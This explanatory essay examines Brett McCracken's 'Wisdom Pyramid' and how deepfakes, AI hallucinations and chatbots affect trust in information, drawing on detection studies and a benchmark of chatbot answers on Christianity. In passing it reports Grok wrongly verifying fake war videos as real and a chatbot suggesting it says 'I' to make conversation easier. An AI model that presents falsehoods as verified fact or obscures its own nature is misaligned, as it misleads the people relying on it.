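# Brett McCracken on truth, deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation

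## What McCracken argued about truth online before generative AI

Brett McCracken (born 1982) is an American evangelical writer whose book *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2021) is about how Christians should choose their sources of information. He is a senior editor and director of communications at The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation that publishes free articles, sermons and podcasts online, and he has served as an elder of Southlands Church in Southern California. He holds a graduate degree in cinema and media studies, according to Faith Today's *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2022), and he used to work in communications at Biola University, a Christian university near Los Angeles. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has applied the book's argument to artificial intelligence. He developed that argument when AI was a minor nuisance, and the book's introduction mentions it as the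 "creepy" software that finishes people's sentences in email.

Post-truth is a condition in which feeling and group loyalty shape belief more than facts do. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, using patterns learned from existing material. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an AI system presents as fact.

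McCracken uses "wisdom" to mean sound judgment that grows from a loving and reverent relationship with God, and he separates it from information and knowledge. Wisdom and knowledge still affect each other. In a passage that The Gospel Coalition quotes in its review of the book, he writes that people become "more or less wise depending on the good or bad knowledge" they take in.

### From a conference slide to a book

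McCracken devised the pyramid for a 2017 talk at Canvas, a conference in Portland, Oregon, that had asked him to speak on how a Christian can find joy in a "fake-news world". He told byFaith, a Presbyterian magazine, that he sketched a ranking of sources modelled on the US government's old Food Pyramid and had a designer friend draw it up. People in the audience photographed the slide and posted it on Instagram, an irony he enjoys. The arrangement seems not to have been settled yet. An undated series, Christians for Social Action's *Building Your Wisdom Pyramid*, treats nature and beauty together and gives the internet and social media a day each, while the book separates nature from beauty and combines the internet with social media.

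McCracken finished the manuscript in December 2019, and Crossway published it in early 2021. The pandemic began in between, and he added it to the introduction as his leading example of what he calls an epistemological crisis, a breakdown in people's ability to know what to trust.

### How people come to believe and share what is false

McCracken explains the problem by comparing information to food. He argues that people consume too much of it, too quickly, and choose only what tastes good to them.

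In *The Wisdom Pyramid*, McCracken begins with the quantity of information online. The internet has unlimited room, so people can publish any theory there, along with material that appears to support it. People who encounter more than they can evaluate use up their energy deciding what matters and what they can ignore. Drawing on Maryanne Wolf, who writes about reading and the brain, McCracken argues that these tired readers fall back on undemanding sources, which tend to be the ones that already agree with them. Platforms detect this preference and supply more of the same. Readers end up with a false belief and with articles, studies and experts to defend it. McCracken observes that during the pandemic, people could find all of these for almost any view of the virus or the lockdowns.

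McCracken draws on Neil Postman, the American media critic who wrote *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), to describe a second kind of damage done by the quantity of information. Postman's "information-action ratio" compares what people learn with what they can do about it. For most of history, he argued, people valued information because it might lead to action. Then the telegraph brought them news from everywhere, much of it about things they could not affect. McCracken's modern examples of such news are protests in Venezuela, a volcanic eruption in New Zealand and a snake in a Florida toilet. Unlike the telegraph, social media lets users reply, but he thinks replying mostly adds noise while feeling like action. He saw the effect in his own congregation, where some members knew more about an obscure Twitter quarrel than about fellow members who needed practical help.

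McCracken returned to Postman in *Scrolling Ourselves to Death: Reclaiming Life in a Digital Age* (2025), which he edited with Ivan Mesa and whose title adapts Postman's. The ratio helps explain why people may not discover that a report is false, which the diet comparison does not. Someone who acts on a false report about their own street soon finds out, but someone who only reads and reposts one about a distant country may never find out, because nothing they do depends on it. This follows from the idea, though McCracken himself uses it mainly to explain anger and helplessness.

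Websites earn money from clicks, and clicks go to whoever publishes first, so reporters and commentators write about events before anyone understands them. Readers also move quickly, skimming from item to item. In a 2021 conference talk, McCracken said that this pace leaves no room for "vetting, fact checking", or for asking whether a story has another side. Readers therefore pass items on before they are corrected, and a correction may never come. He says haste has led major institutions into error too, naming the *New York Times* and the US Centers for Disease Control. Each error reduces trust, until people doubt every source equally and rely only on themselves.

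McCracken's third cause is the habit of looking inward for truth, which he traces back to the Enlightenment. He holds that the internet now supports this habit with feeds and recommendations built around each user's tastes. In the talk, he compared trusting one's gut about information to walking through a forest and eating whichever mushroom looks good. People who do this, he argues, end up with separate sets of facts and can no longer correct one another. His most serious example is the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, by people who had become convinced by what they saw online that the presidential election was stolen.

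He pairs them with people at "the other extreme", who found any question about the vote unthinkable. The two groups are not equivalent, because the first believed something false and the second was, at worst, too incurious about something true. His diagnosis does not distinguish people with narrow media diets who are right from those who are wrong.

McCracken's evidence for the three causes is also weaker than his confident prose suggests. He supports his claim about the misery of the smartphone age with surveys and the work of the psychologist Jean Twenge, whose graphs show mental illness among young people rising after 2007, the year of the first iPhone. "Surely that is not a coincidence", he writes, but he is guessing at a cause because the dates match. He offers mostly examples to show that overload or haste leads to false beliefs. These make the link plausible, but they do not establish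 how many people share a falsehood because they hurried, and how many share it because it helps their side and would have done so even after a week's thought.

### Truth as something found

McCracken's complaint about technology rests on a claim about truth itself. Crossway's *The Depressing Dead End of “Your Truth”*, an excerpt from the book, criticizes a line in Oprah Winfrey's 2018 Golden Globes speech that praised "speaking your truth" as a powerful tool. McCracken answers that people may choose where to look for truth and how to apply it, but that "we don't get to choose whether or not something is true." Instead, they search for truth and accept it, even when it contradicts their feelings. If each person's truth were its own authority, two people who disagreed would have no shared standard to appeal to, and power would decide between them.

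On *Think Biblically*, a podcast from Biola's school of theology, McCracken illustrated this with traffic lights. If one driver's truth is that red means go and another's is that green does, they could collide. The example suits his purpose poorly, because red means stop only by agreement. It shows that a society needs common rules. The weather, which he brings up elsewhere, is a better example, because it is either raining or not, whatever a person's politics.

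He also ties truth to God. *Time*'s cover read "Is God Dead?" in 1966 and, in the same design, "Is Truth Dead?" in 2017. McCracken reads the second question as the result of the first, because he thinks that without God as the ultimate standard, only individual interpretations remain. Many atheists would accept everything he says about rain but reject this claim, because they think facts hold whether or not God or any person affirms them. The case against "your truth" doesn't depend on the link to God, though the order of the pyramid does.

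### The levels and their reasons

McCracken ranks sources by how close they are to God, whom he regards as the source of wisdom. The Bible is at the base because he considers it God's direct speech and the only infallible source. He also uses it to judge everything above it. The church comes second, as God's presence among his people. Its members read Scripture together, and in a varied congregation they can point out one another's blind spots. Nature is third because God made it, and it has the further advantage of being politically neutral.

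The principle of nearness does not explain the order above nature, since human beings make both books and art. McCracken puts books fourth largely because reading demands long attention to another person's view and trains what he calls the ability to entertain a thought without assenting to it. He recommends old books and books by people the reader expects to disagree with. Beauty, meaning music, film and the other arts, comes fifth. He reviews films for a living and does not think art is unimportant, but he says it leaves more room for people to twist the truth. The internet and social media are at the tip, where the Food Pyramid had fats, oils and sweets.

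In Crossway's *Inherent Dangers of the Information Age*, a podcast from February 2021, McCracken called the placement of some levels "a little arbitrary" and said they could change places, though the base should stay where it is. He does not prescribe how much of each source to take in. He doubts that anyone will spend more hours a day reading the Bible than online, and wants people to notice which source they use to judge the others. Most people who see the graphic tell him that they have the order upside down in their own lives.

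McCracken's rule for the tip of the pyramid is to go online only for a purpose and stay only as long as that purpose requires. In Crossway's *Advice for Wisely Navigating the Internet*, he explains that trouble starts when people open their phones to fill five spare minutes without a purpose, because the algorithm then determines what they see. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition tried to live this way in January 2021 but lasted less than a week. He reinstalled his social media apps on the day of the Capitol riot to follow every update, which suggests that the rule is hardest to keep when rumours are most widespread.

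### What he says about checking a claim

McCracken's advice on whether to believe or pass on a particular claim is scattered and consists of questions and attitudes. He wants readers to ask whether a source is good and can be trusted, whether they should really retweet something, and whether a story leaves out a larger context. He tells people to sit on an opinion before posting it to Facebook. He asks non-experts to give weight to those who have spent their lives on a subject, though he grants that specialists have blind spots too. Sakač (2023), in *Brett McCracken. The Wisdom Pyramid*, lists the habits the book recommends online: go with a purpose, look for quality, slow down, seek out what challenges your views, and share what is good.

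Scripture is the only test McCracken describes as decisive. When a passage in a book or film seems doubtful, he says, a Christian should ask what the Bible says about it. This can settle a question of doctrine or conduct for someone who accepts the Bible's authority, but it cannot establish whether a photograph is recent or a study of a virus is sound, and his own examples involve claims of this kind. For these he recommends only patience, saying in 2021 that the truth about a new virus is not available in the first week or even the first year.

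Other evangelicals were more practical. In January 2017, months before the Portland talk, the pastor Karl Vaters gave readers of Christianity Today a four-step check to run on any story that "gets your blood pumping" before they posted it. McCracken offers no such procedure in his talk or interviews. He describes the sort of person who will be hard to fool, but even that person needs a way to find out where a picture came from.

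### Reviews, and the trouble with ranking a medium

Reviewers mostly preferred the book's diagnosis to its cure. DBTS's *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2021), a review from a Baptist seminary in Detroit, reports that a whole reading group found the second half less incisive than the first. McCracken, by contrast, told byFaith that he would rather his sons were drawn by the second half than convinced by the first. He also conceded that its answers are old, and called the book "so basic, that it is novel". Publishers Weekly's *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2020) judged the book "rudimentary" and complained that it emphasizes meeting in person but barely addresses social distancing. The date of the manuscript partly explains that omission. Sakač thought the pyramid was a borrowed and dated device, and the US government had indeed dropped its Food Pyramid in 2011.

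John Dyer, a theologian at Dallas Theological Seminary, raised a harder problem in Christianity Today's *After Binging on the Internet in 2020, We Need a Major Knowledge-Diet Overhaul*, which is that one level of the pyramid can affect another. A pastor he knew had preached through Micah, a biblical prophet concerned with justice, and a member of the congregation asked for "more Paul and less prophets", apparently because Micah sounded like opinions he had learned online to dislike. Such a man could sincerely place the Bible at the base of his pyramid, and what he read online would still determine which parts of it he heard. McCracken's best answer is the church, where others can correct a lone reader. But members of a congregation may well see the same things online, so Dyer also wants people to have friendships outside their own church.

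The design also mixes sources with a medium. The Bible and nature are sources, but the internet carries scholarship, sermons and Scripture itself, so it is unclear where a Bible on a phone belongs. Jen Wilkin, a Bible teacher, had argued in Christianity Today (2019) that social media helps or harms depending on who is using it, like a crowded room that holds both wise people and fools. McCracken concedes much of this. In Crossway's *3 Ways the Internet and Social Media Benefit Wisdom*, another excerpt from the book, he describes a pastor in rural India who will never attend a seminary but can study theology online. He even credits online crowds with catching liars: "Lies will inevitably be exposed." That claim is hard to reconcile with his chapters on haste, and the same excerpt lists rapidly spreading falsehoods among the downsides of going viral.

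McCracken's defence is that a medium trains its users regardless of its content. Postman held the same position, as did Marshall McLuhan before him. Econlib's *Mir McLuhanism* summarises McLuhan's view as being that a medium's nature affects people more than its content does. Someone reading a sermon on a phone is one tap from a quarrel, and brings to the sermon habits learned from quarrelling online. McCracken therefore judges time online by whether it sends people back to the lower levels of the pyramid, and he classes his own employer's website as dessert.

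The defence justifies the pyramid as a guide to attention, ranking the conditions in which people tend to judge well. It doesn't justify using the pyramid to rank the credibility of sources, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether it appears in a book or on a screen. Someone who uses the pyramid to decide which sources to believe will trust a bad book over a good website.

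## How synthetic images and fabricated text weaken trust in sources

In *The Wisdom Pyramid*, McCracken blamed bad judgment on too much information, taken in too fast and chosen to suit the reader. Generative AI can also mislead a slow, open-minded reader, because a photograph may show something that never happened. McCracken has said little about deepfakes. The fullest argument about them from his circle is a 2026 article by The Gospel Coalition on the habits and values that AI "suggests" to its users, which is best treated as the organisation's view and not as evidence of his own.

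The article lists "simulation" among these suggestions. It says that AI images used to be easy to detect but no longer are, and that AI video, audio and text improve daily. It predicts that machines may soon produce most of what is online. Because people get nearly all their information through screens, it says, they will struggle to know whether anything they see, hear or read is real. The article calls this an "epistemological upheaval".

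McCracken argues that as fakes become convincing and easy to make, people can no longer tell whether an item is real by looking at it. He leaves mostly implicit that people then begin to doubt genuine material too, but his advice depends on this, because he tells Christians to become "much more skeptical of digital evidence" and to rely more on "tangible, embodied life".

### The reading list of books that did not exist

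The article's main example is a summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* published in 2025. People quickly discovered that many of the books did not exist. The writer had used AI to produce the list, and it had hallucinated titles. The Gospel Coalition calls this an "ominous warning" and wonders how many journalists now write nothing except ChatGPT prompts.

The case supports only part of the article's argument. An invented title looks just like a real one, but anyone could have caught the error by searching for the books in a library catalogue, and readers did find out fast. The newspaper failed to do the checking that readers assume a newspaper does before it prints a list. A reader who remembers the episode has a reason to trust the paper's next list less. But in its question about journalists, the article generalizes from one writer to a whole profession without evidence, which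 is itself a small example of the spreading doubt it warns about.

### What McCracken says about machine-made work

McCracken's own comments come from a 2026 interview on *Silicon Spiritualities*, a Gospel Coalition podcast hosted by Christopher Watkin. He describes Holy Groove, an AI "artist" whose Christian songs have many streams on Spotify. He finds the songs beautiful and easy to listen to, but once he learns that no person made them, he loses interest and listening feels like "a waste of my time". He regards attention to art as a way of loving one's neighbour, and Holy Groove's songs give him no neighbour to love. Watkin also asks him to imagine that an AI had written *Hamlet*, word for word. McCracken grants that people can feel real emotion at AI-made art, but says that learning an AI had written the play would make "a world of difference" to him.

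McCracken's reaction to Holy Groove supports the claim that looking at something, or in this case listening to it, is not enough to establish where it came from. He had to find out from another source. But his objection has little to do with deception. If Spotify labelled every Holy Groove song as machine-made, nobody would be fooled, and he would still not want to listen. The origin of a bombing video matters for a different reason. The video is evidence of the bombing only if someone filmed it.

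Later Watkin mentions the "fire hose" of AI content, including slop (cheap, mass-produced AI material) and deepfakes, and asks how it forms people. McCracken answers that companies make money by capturing attention and that algorithms learn what each user finds hard to resist, leaving little attention for God. He does not discuss whether the content is true, but Watkin had asked about attention, so the omission doesn't show that McCracken thinks deception unimportant. His answer applies equally to genuine videos, and he adds that even excellent podcasts can crowd out the quiet he wants people to keep. He also contributed to *The AI Apocalypse*, a collection edited by Hansen and Flowers. The book's description mentions chapters on subjects such as community, work, art and death, but does not mention deepfakes.

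### Can people still tell?

Good evidence supports the claim that convincing fakes have become easy to make. WBUR (2025), a Boston public radio station, described how Sora, OpenAI's video app, let anyone with a smartphone make lifelike video from a short text prompt. Some users made fake news interviews about food stamps, and Fox News at first reported some of these clips as real. Around the same time, WNYC's *Avoiding Fake News in the AI Era* noted that OpenAI and Google had dropped their bans on photorealistic images of real people. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks the quality of fake faces, voices and bodies rose during 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected. Lyu (2026) writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

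Experiments on still images have had more mixed results. The most encouraging come from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026. The portraits were drawn from a pool of 70 real photographs and 140 images from two leading AI systems. On average people were right 85.2% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI images are no longer easy to detect. That figure somewhat overstates their skill, because two-thirds of the pool was AI-made. If the draws matched the pool, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The AI portraits also date from July 2025, and image generators have improved since.

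Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a much worse result from a similar task. His 165 participants also judged 20 images at a time, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Practice helped only a little. Pavão had chosen 120 difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. People who set out to deceive can also generate many pictures and post the best, so his figure may be the better guide to deliberate fakes. Hany Farid, who runs similar tests at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science Friday that people perform at chance on still images.

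Kim and Kim also found that, among people who took the test on a phone, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional year of age, or about 24 points across a forty-year age difference. The decline was less than half as steep on computers. The evidence against smartphones in McCracken's book concerned young people, but young adults did best on this task.

Video seems harder to judge. In the experiment behind *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), researchers recorded people's answers, brain responses and eye movements as they watched real and deepfake clips. None of the three reliably separated real clips from fakes, so viewers' brains and eyes had not picked up a difference that their answers missed. Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* mentions a London School of Economics experiment in which people correctly identified fake videos about 60% of the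 time.

There is less evidence on voices. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), an article on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at telling AI-generated images, audio and text from real ones. Criminals already exploit this weakness by cloning a person's voice and phoning their relatives with an invented emergency.

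People may trust a poor deepfake less even when no one has asked them to look for fakes. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 American adults a seven-minute lesson on viruses, either in the original recording or in a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Viewers found the lesson less credible when it had the flaws typical of deepfakes, though they learned about as much from it. But the experiment used the tools available in September 2023, and as those flaws disappear, viewers lose the cue that made them wary.

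The experiments support a narrower claim than the article's. Many people can still spot an ordinary AI portrait when asked to look for one, but they may not notice anything wrong with a well-chosen image or a good video.

### Fake footage from a real war

Fakes do most harm when people urgently want pictures and few genuine ones are available. *Be Berean in the Age of AI News*, by Chris Turner, communications director for Tennessee Baptists, describes AI-generated videos that appeared on X in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran. They showed an Iranian counterstrike on Tel Aviv and an attack on the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, and posts of such footage reached millions of people. When BBC journalists asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to verify the videos, it wrongly identified them as real. A user who doubted the videos and checked them with Grok would have ended up more confident in the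 fake.

View counts don't show how many people believed what they saw. In *Eating the Future*, Crawford describes a wartime AI image from the official X account of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in which missiles rise beneath verses from the Quran. It had more than six million views, but like a poster, it could stir viewers who didn't take it for a photograph.

The advice to depend on embodied life is also hard to apply to the Dubai video. Someone who gets a panicked call in a daughter's voice can hang up and call the daughter, but someone in Tennessee who wants to know whether a tower in Dubai is burning has to rely on other people's cameras and reports. Postman's complaint about news that people can't act on suggests that most people in Tennessee don't need to know within the hour, though this doesn't help anyone with family in Dubai.

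### When people doubt what is real

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains when people know fakes exist and so doubt genuine evidence. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander shown giving an unlawful order in a genuine video can say that someone cloned his voice. He may benefit even if the judges never believe him, because the court may still have to deal with the challenge. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns Sudan, explains that ordinary people can likewise reject correct but unwelcome information by assuming that it might be a deepfake.

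This is a problem for the advice to become "much more skeptical of digital evidence". Being more sceptical of everything protects people from the fake video of Dubai, but it also helps the commander. People need to doubt fakes more than they doubt genuine items, and the advice does not help them do that.

Tests that include genuine images give some idea of how far doubt has spread. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people judging everyday scenes rejected 20% of the real images but accepted about 42% of the AI ones. Overall, they called about 61% of the images real when only half were. In a second group of scenarios, they caught only 40% of the fakes and leaned even further towards belief. Kim and Kim note that several earlier studies found the same bias towards accepting material as authentic. Even people who knew that a test contained fakes erred more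 often by trusting than by doubting. A laboratory task can't show how the same people would treat a video that embarrasses a politician they support, which is where the liar's dividend should be largest.

Genuine footage can also lose credibility for reasons unrelated to AI. In another experiment, Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over the real recording of the virus lesson. Viewers trusted the lesson less, although its words had not changed. The researchers did not test news footage, but the result suggests that a shaky, compressed phone video from a real war could look less trustworthy than a polished fake.

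Teaching people about fakes need not make them distrust everything, though it may if the lesson covers only fakes. Earlier training in what to look for made people better at detecting deepfakes but not at recognising real images as real, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). In that paper's own study, US government analysts took a 30-minute session in 2024 with 50 AI images and seven real ones, and became better at telling the two apart. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, learning from a few examples raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56% and on real ones from 78% to 82%.

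### Is the trouble in the technology or in the people?

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, agrees with much of the diagnosis but rejects the despair. In *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026), he argues that AI matters mainly because it makes fakes so easy to produce, and that dismissing real content is now a far bigger problem than believing fakes. He thinks people should withhold judgment on a picture or video until someone has verified it, but he denies that the world is already post-truth, "unless we believe that we are". He writes that most information online is still accurate, that trusted sources remain, and that most items take only a minute or two to check.

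Novella gives no figures for these claims. The *Sun-Times* list fits his view well, since anyone could look up the titles. The war footage fits it less well, because in the first hours there may be no reliable report to compare it with. Checking a hundred items at two minutes each would also take more than three hours, so checking works only for people who first decide which few claims matter to them. Even a successful check may not undo the effect of a fake. Turner describes an experiment in which deepfake videos still influenced people who had been told the videos were fabricated. He concludes that these people "chose to believe it anyway", but a video can influence people without their choosing to believe it.

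Samuel D. James, an editor at Crossway who also writes for The Gospel Coalition, doubts that most people want to check whether what they see is real. In WORLD's *AI and the crisis of truth*, he describes a Facebook post with an AI-generated picture of Willie Nelson playing guitar at the bedside of the dying Ozzy Osbourne. Many commenters recognised the fake, but the most popular comments rebuked them for caring, because the story had a good message about loving people. James thinks so much fakery is wearing down people's desire to know what is true. He argues that the underlying motive is older than AI, and that people use technology to lie and to escape because reality exposes their limits and selfish desires.

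James's evidence is a single comment thread, and the motive he describes doesn't account for people who were simply mistaken, as Fox News seems to have been. Nor can it explain by itself why the problem has grown so quickly, since people wanted to avoid reality long before 2022. A better explanation is that fakes have become easier to make. But James does identify a problem that Novella's advice to spend a minute checking can't solve, which is that some people already know a picture is fake and share it anyway.

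Psychologists have a similar disagreement about why people believe false news, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* summarises both sides. One explanation is that people don't stop to reflect. Its supporters found that people who did badly on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to believe fake news, whatever their politics, though that study used written stories, not video. The other explanation is that loyalty to a party or group shapes what people remember and how they judge evidence. McCracken's complaint about haste fits the first explanation, and James's complaint about motive is closer to the second. If the second is right, giving people more time may only help them justify what they already believe.

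People can enjoy AI-made material and still care about truth. 404 Media's *Why Do Christians Love AI Slop?* describes a YouTube channel, The AI Bible, whose imitation film trailer for the Bible has 1.7 million views. Its viewers presumably know that nobody filmed the sea parting, and they may watch it much as they would look at a painting of the scene. The Nelson post was different because it made a false claim about two real men.

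## Why he says a chatbot's answer is information and not wisdom

McCracken's main complaint about chatbots applies even when their answers are true. He made it in *From Data to Discernment*, an essay for Logos, a company that makes Bible-study software. The essay is undated but probably from 2023 or 2024, because it treats ChatGPT as a novelty and its author's note doesn't mention *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, which was published in 2025.

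McCracken says AI is good at sorting, combining and summarising huge amounts of knowledge very quickly. He is happy for pastors to use it as a research assistant that parses biblical languages or works through cross-references. But he thinks AI can't tell why a problem is a problem, decide which of two problems matters more, or judge either one morally. In his view AI can inform people, but evaluating problems in these ways takes wisdom, which he says only humans can have.

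### What the argument rests on

McCracken's core argument is theological. He argues that wisdom comes from knowing, loving and revering God, which only human beings can do because God made them in his image. A machine therefore can't be wise. This conclusion follows from the premises, and no improvement in AI could count against it. A reader who rejects the premises is left only with a definition of wisdom that excludes machines.

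McCracken's definition of wisdom also excludes some people. He writes that humans who choose not to love can't be wise, and that many brilliant people with several doctorates are angry and narcissistic. Yet he tells non-experts to give weight to specialists, and he doesn't require the specialists to be loving. A source can be right about a virus without being wise in his sense, so a chatbot's lack of wisdom is not in itself a reason to doubt its facts.

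Researchers could test the essay's claims about whether AI can rank concerns or assess a moral problem by comparing chatbots' advice with people's. McCracken reports no such test, but his main claim doesn't need one, because he would still say that a chatbot had no reverence for God even if it gave excellent moral advice every time.

In his 2026 interview with The Gospel Coalition, McCracken added that wisdom needs a body, suffering and limits. He argued that the fear of God is an emotion and that emotions belong to embodied beings, so AI can only perform them, as a good actor does. He pointed to Job, whom God taught through suffering, and to Psalm 90, which asks God to teach people to number their days. He thinks even an AI with something like self-awareness would lack this sense of being a fragile creature. Watkin, the host, raised the objection that engineers might build an AI that suffers,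 and replied that imitating suffering is different from taking part in the human condition. Watkin accepted that he might not be able to tell the two apart by watching, so his distinction, too, rests on a prior belief about what machines are.

The point about suffering explains how people become wise better than it explains whose advice is worth taking. Readers of Job learn from someone else's suffering, and a chatbot can pass on what sufferers have written. But a widow who says grief eases has evidence from her own life, while a chatbot that says so relies only on evidence from other people's lives.

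### ChatGPT's answer about itself

McCracken also asked ChatGPT whether artificial intelligence can be wise. In about three seconds, it answered in two paragraphs that AI can't be wise, at least not as a human can, because AI lacks consciousness, empathy and experience. He introduces the answer with "It seems AI agrees."

The answer shows what that version of ChatGPT tended to produce when someone asked this question. It is not evidence that machines lack wisdom, because by McCracken's own account the program has no insight into itself. If the answer had been yes, he would have had good reason to dismiss it. The answer is also weaker than his claim, because it describes the missing qualities as "not yet" within reach, while he says they never will be, and it doesn't mention God.

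Keith Plummer, dean of the divinity school at Cairn University, was more suspicious of such answers. In The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?*, he recalls asking a chatbot why it used "I" if it had no self. It replied that this made conversation easier for him. Plummer suspected that someone wanted users to forget they were dealing with an algorithm.

### The claim about new knowledge

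McCracken's empirical claim in the essay that AI "does not create new knowledge" is false, and may have been false when he wrote it. In December 2023 *Nature* published *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, in which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. A language model writes short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a many-dimensional grid someone can pick without any three lying in a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The largest set mathematicians had known had 496, so the result is new knowledge in any ordinary sense.

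McCracken has since become less sure of the point. In the 2026 interview he said that AI will "arguably" always depend on original human work, but he raised the objection that people also create by remixing what they have taken in. The essay also claims that AI doesn't originate questions, and this example doesn't contradict that, because mathematicians posed the problem.

McCracken's claim about wisdom also still holds, because he never made discovery a condition of wisdom and he expected AI to surpass people in knowledge. A larger cap set doesn't help a mathematician decide whether to spend the next ten years on geometry or with a sick parent. McCracken has that sort of question in mind when he says AI can't tell people how to live.

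### How well chatbots inform

McCracken's slogan may also give AI too much credit, because he assumes that AI informs. He writes that AI quickly finds the right answer to complicated questions, and he imagines that ChatGPT could list ten true things about God on request. The essay doesn't discuss hallucinations. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an academic article from 2025, argues that they will persist as long as chatbots work by predicting the next piece of text. It cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was significantly less likely to hallucinate than earlier models, but adds that performance still varied from task to task.

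A single error figure can also mislead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model.

The rate measures how often a model guessed, rather than admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, guesses wrongly at six and declines four. Its rate is 60%. Another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly at six and declines 54, so its rate is 10%, though both gave six false answers. The rate is still useful for judging whether a confident tone means anything.

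A voter who wants to know a registration deadline needs the right date, which the local election office can provide, not wisdom in McCracken's sense. McCracken's distinction between information and wisdom is of little help if a chatbot gets the date wrong, because a false deadline is neither wisdom nor good information.

More recently, in the 2026 interview, he warned that AI will "blur that distinction" between information and wisdom, because its answers are sophisticated enough for some people to mistake them for wisdom. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, a 2025 report by Michael S. Graham, helps explain how this could happen. People searching Google used to type a question and choose which links to click. A chatbot makes that selection for them, and they may not know how. This is a problem for the claim "AI informs. Wisdom evaluates", because a chatbot that has ranked sources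 and left some out has already done part of the evaluating, well or badly.

### Grading chatbots against a creed

Graham, who works at The Gospel Coalition's Keller Center, wanted to know where this selection leads people who ask about Christianity. He took seven of the questions people most often ask Google, including "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Is the Bible reliable?", and put them to seven widely used AI platforms. He used the free versions and gave no context, as an ordinary user might. Seven Christian scholars then graded the answers by hand, using rubrics they had helped to edit. The scholars included Peter J. Williams, who runs the Tyndale House research centre in Cambridge, and Gavin Ortlund, a historical theologian.

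A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, an ancient summary of Christian belief. A score of 80 or more meant that it also matched the emphasis of The Gospel Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant confessions.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, came first, with Perplexity close behind, and the answers from both generally steered readers towards Christianity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o set Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views side by side. Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hedged more, and Meta's Llama came last with short, heavily qualified answers. Even DeepSeek averaged only 69, and that was after Graham set aside two questions it had done badly on. The platforms' average passed 57 on only one question, "What is the gospel?", where it was 66.

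DeepSeek's answer on the resurrection included the statement that many scholars consider it highly probable, while Llama's was that there is "limited empirical evidence to support or refute" it. The graders preferred DeepSeek's answer, but a panel of secular historians might well have preferred Llama's. On this question the score measures agreement with a creed, which is a measure of truth only for someone who already believes it. By contrast, historians of any faith or none can assess an answer to "Was Jesus a real person?" Llama typically opened by calling his existence a matter of "ongoing debate", which understates how widely historians accept it.

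The line between neutral and unhelpful answers was also a matter of judgment. The report lists Claude among three platforms that lead readers away from Christianity, but *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* groups it with Gemini and GPT-4o, which covered all sides. G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), a set of slides about the same test, also counts three platforms that covered all sides and only two that lead people away.

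Graham's explanation for the differences is less well supported than the scores. He attributes the differences mainly to alignment, the work companies do to shape a model's behaviour, and says no other theory accounts for them. But he notes in his report that Perplexity searches the web and draws on several models, and that Grok relies on posts from X and Reddit. The later slides also list citation preferences and model weights as causes. He treats identical opening sentences as a sign of human interference, but a model that favours likely wording will often open the same way when given the same question, even if nobody wrote the sentence for it.

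The report's most useful finding may be that every platform could score 100 if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. This helps a pastor who wants a summary of Presbyterian teaching. But a Christian who gets an orthodox answer this way learns nothing about whether orthodoxy is true, because the request determined the answer. McCracken made the same complaint about feeds that show people what they already agree with.

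### Does outsourced thinking weaken judgment?

McCracken fears that people who let AI think for them will lose the ability to think for themselves. In the 2026 interview he compared thinking to a muscle that wastes away without use, and imagined a time when no one can assess anything deeply anymore. *Scrolling Ourselves to Death Part 2*, the notes to a 2025 episode of the podcast Michael Easley inContext on which he was the guest, cites an MIT study that seems to support him. According to the notes, the study found a 47% drop in neural connectivity among heavy AI users, "proving our brains are thinking less". The quoted words are the show's rather than McCracken's, though the notes say he shares the concern.

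For the study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues assigned 54 people, mostly students in the Boston area, to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Everyone wrote in three sessions, on questions from an American college-entrance test, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers estimated how strongly different brain regions influenced one another. These connections were strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

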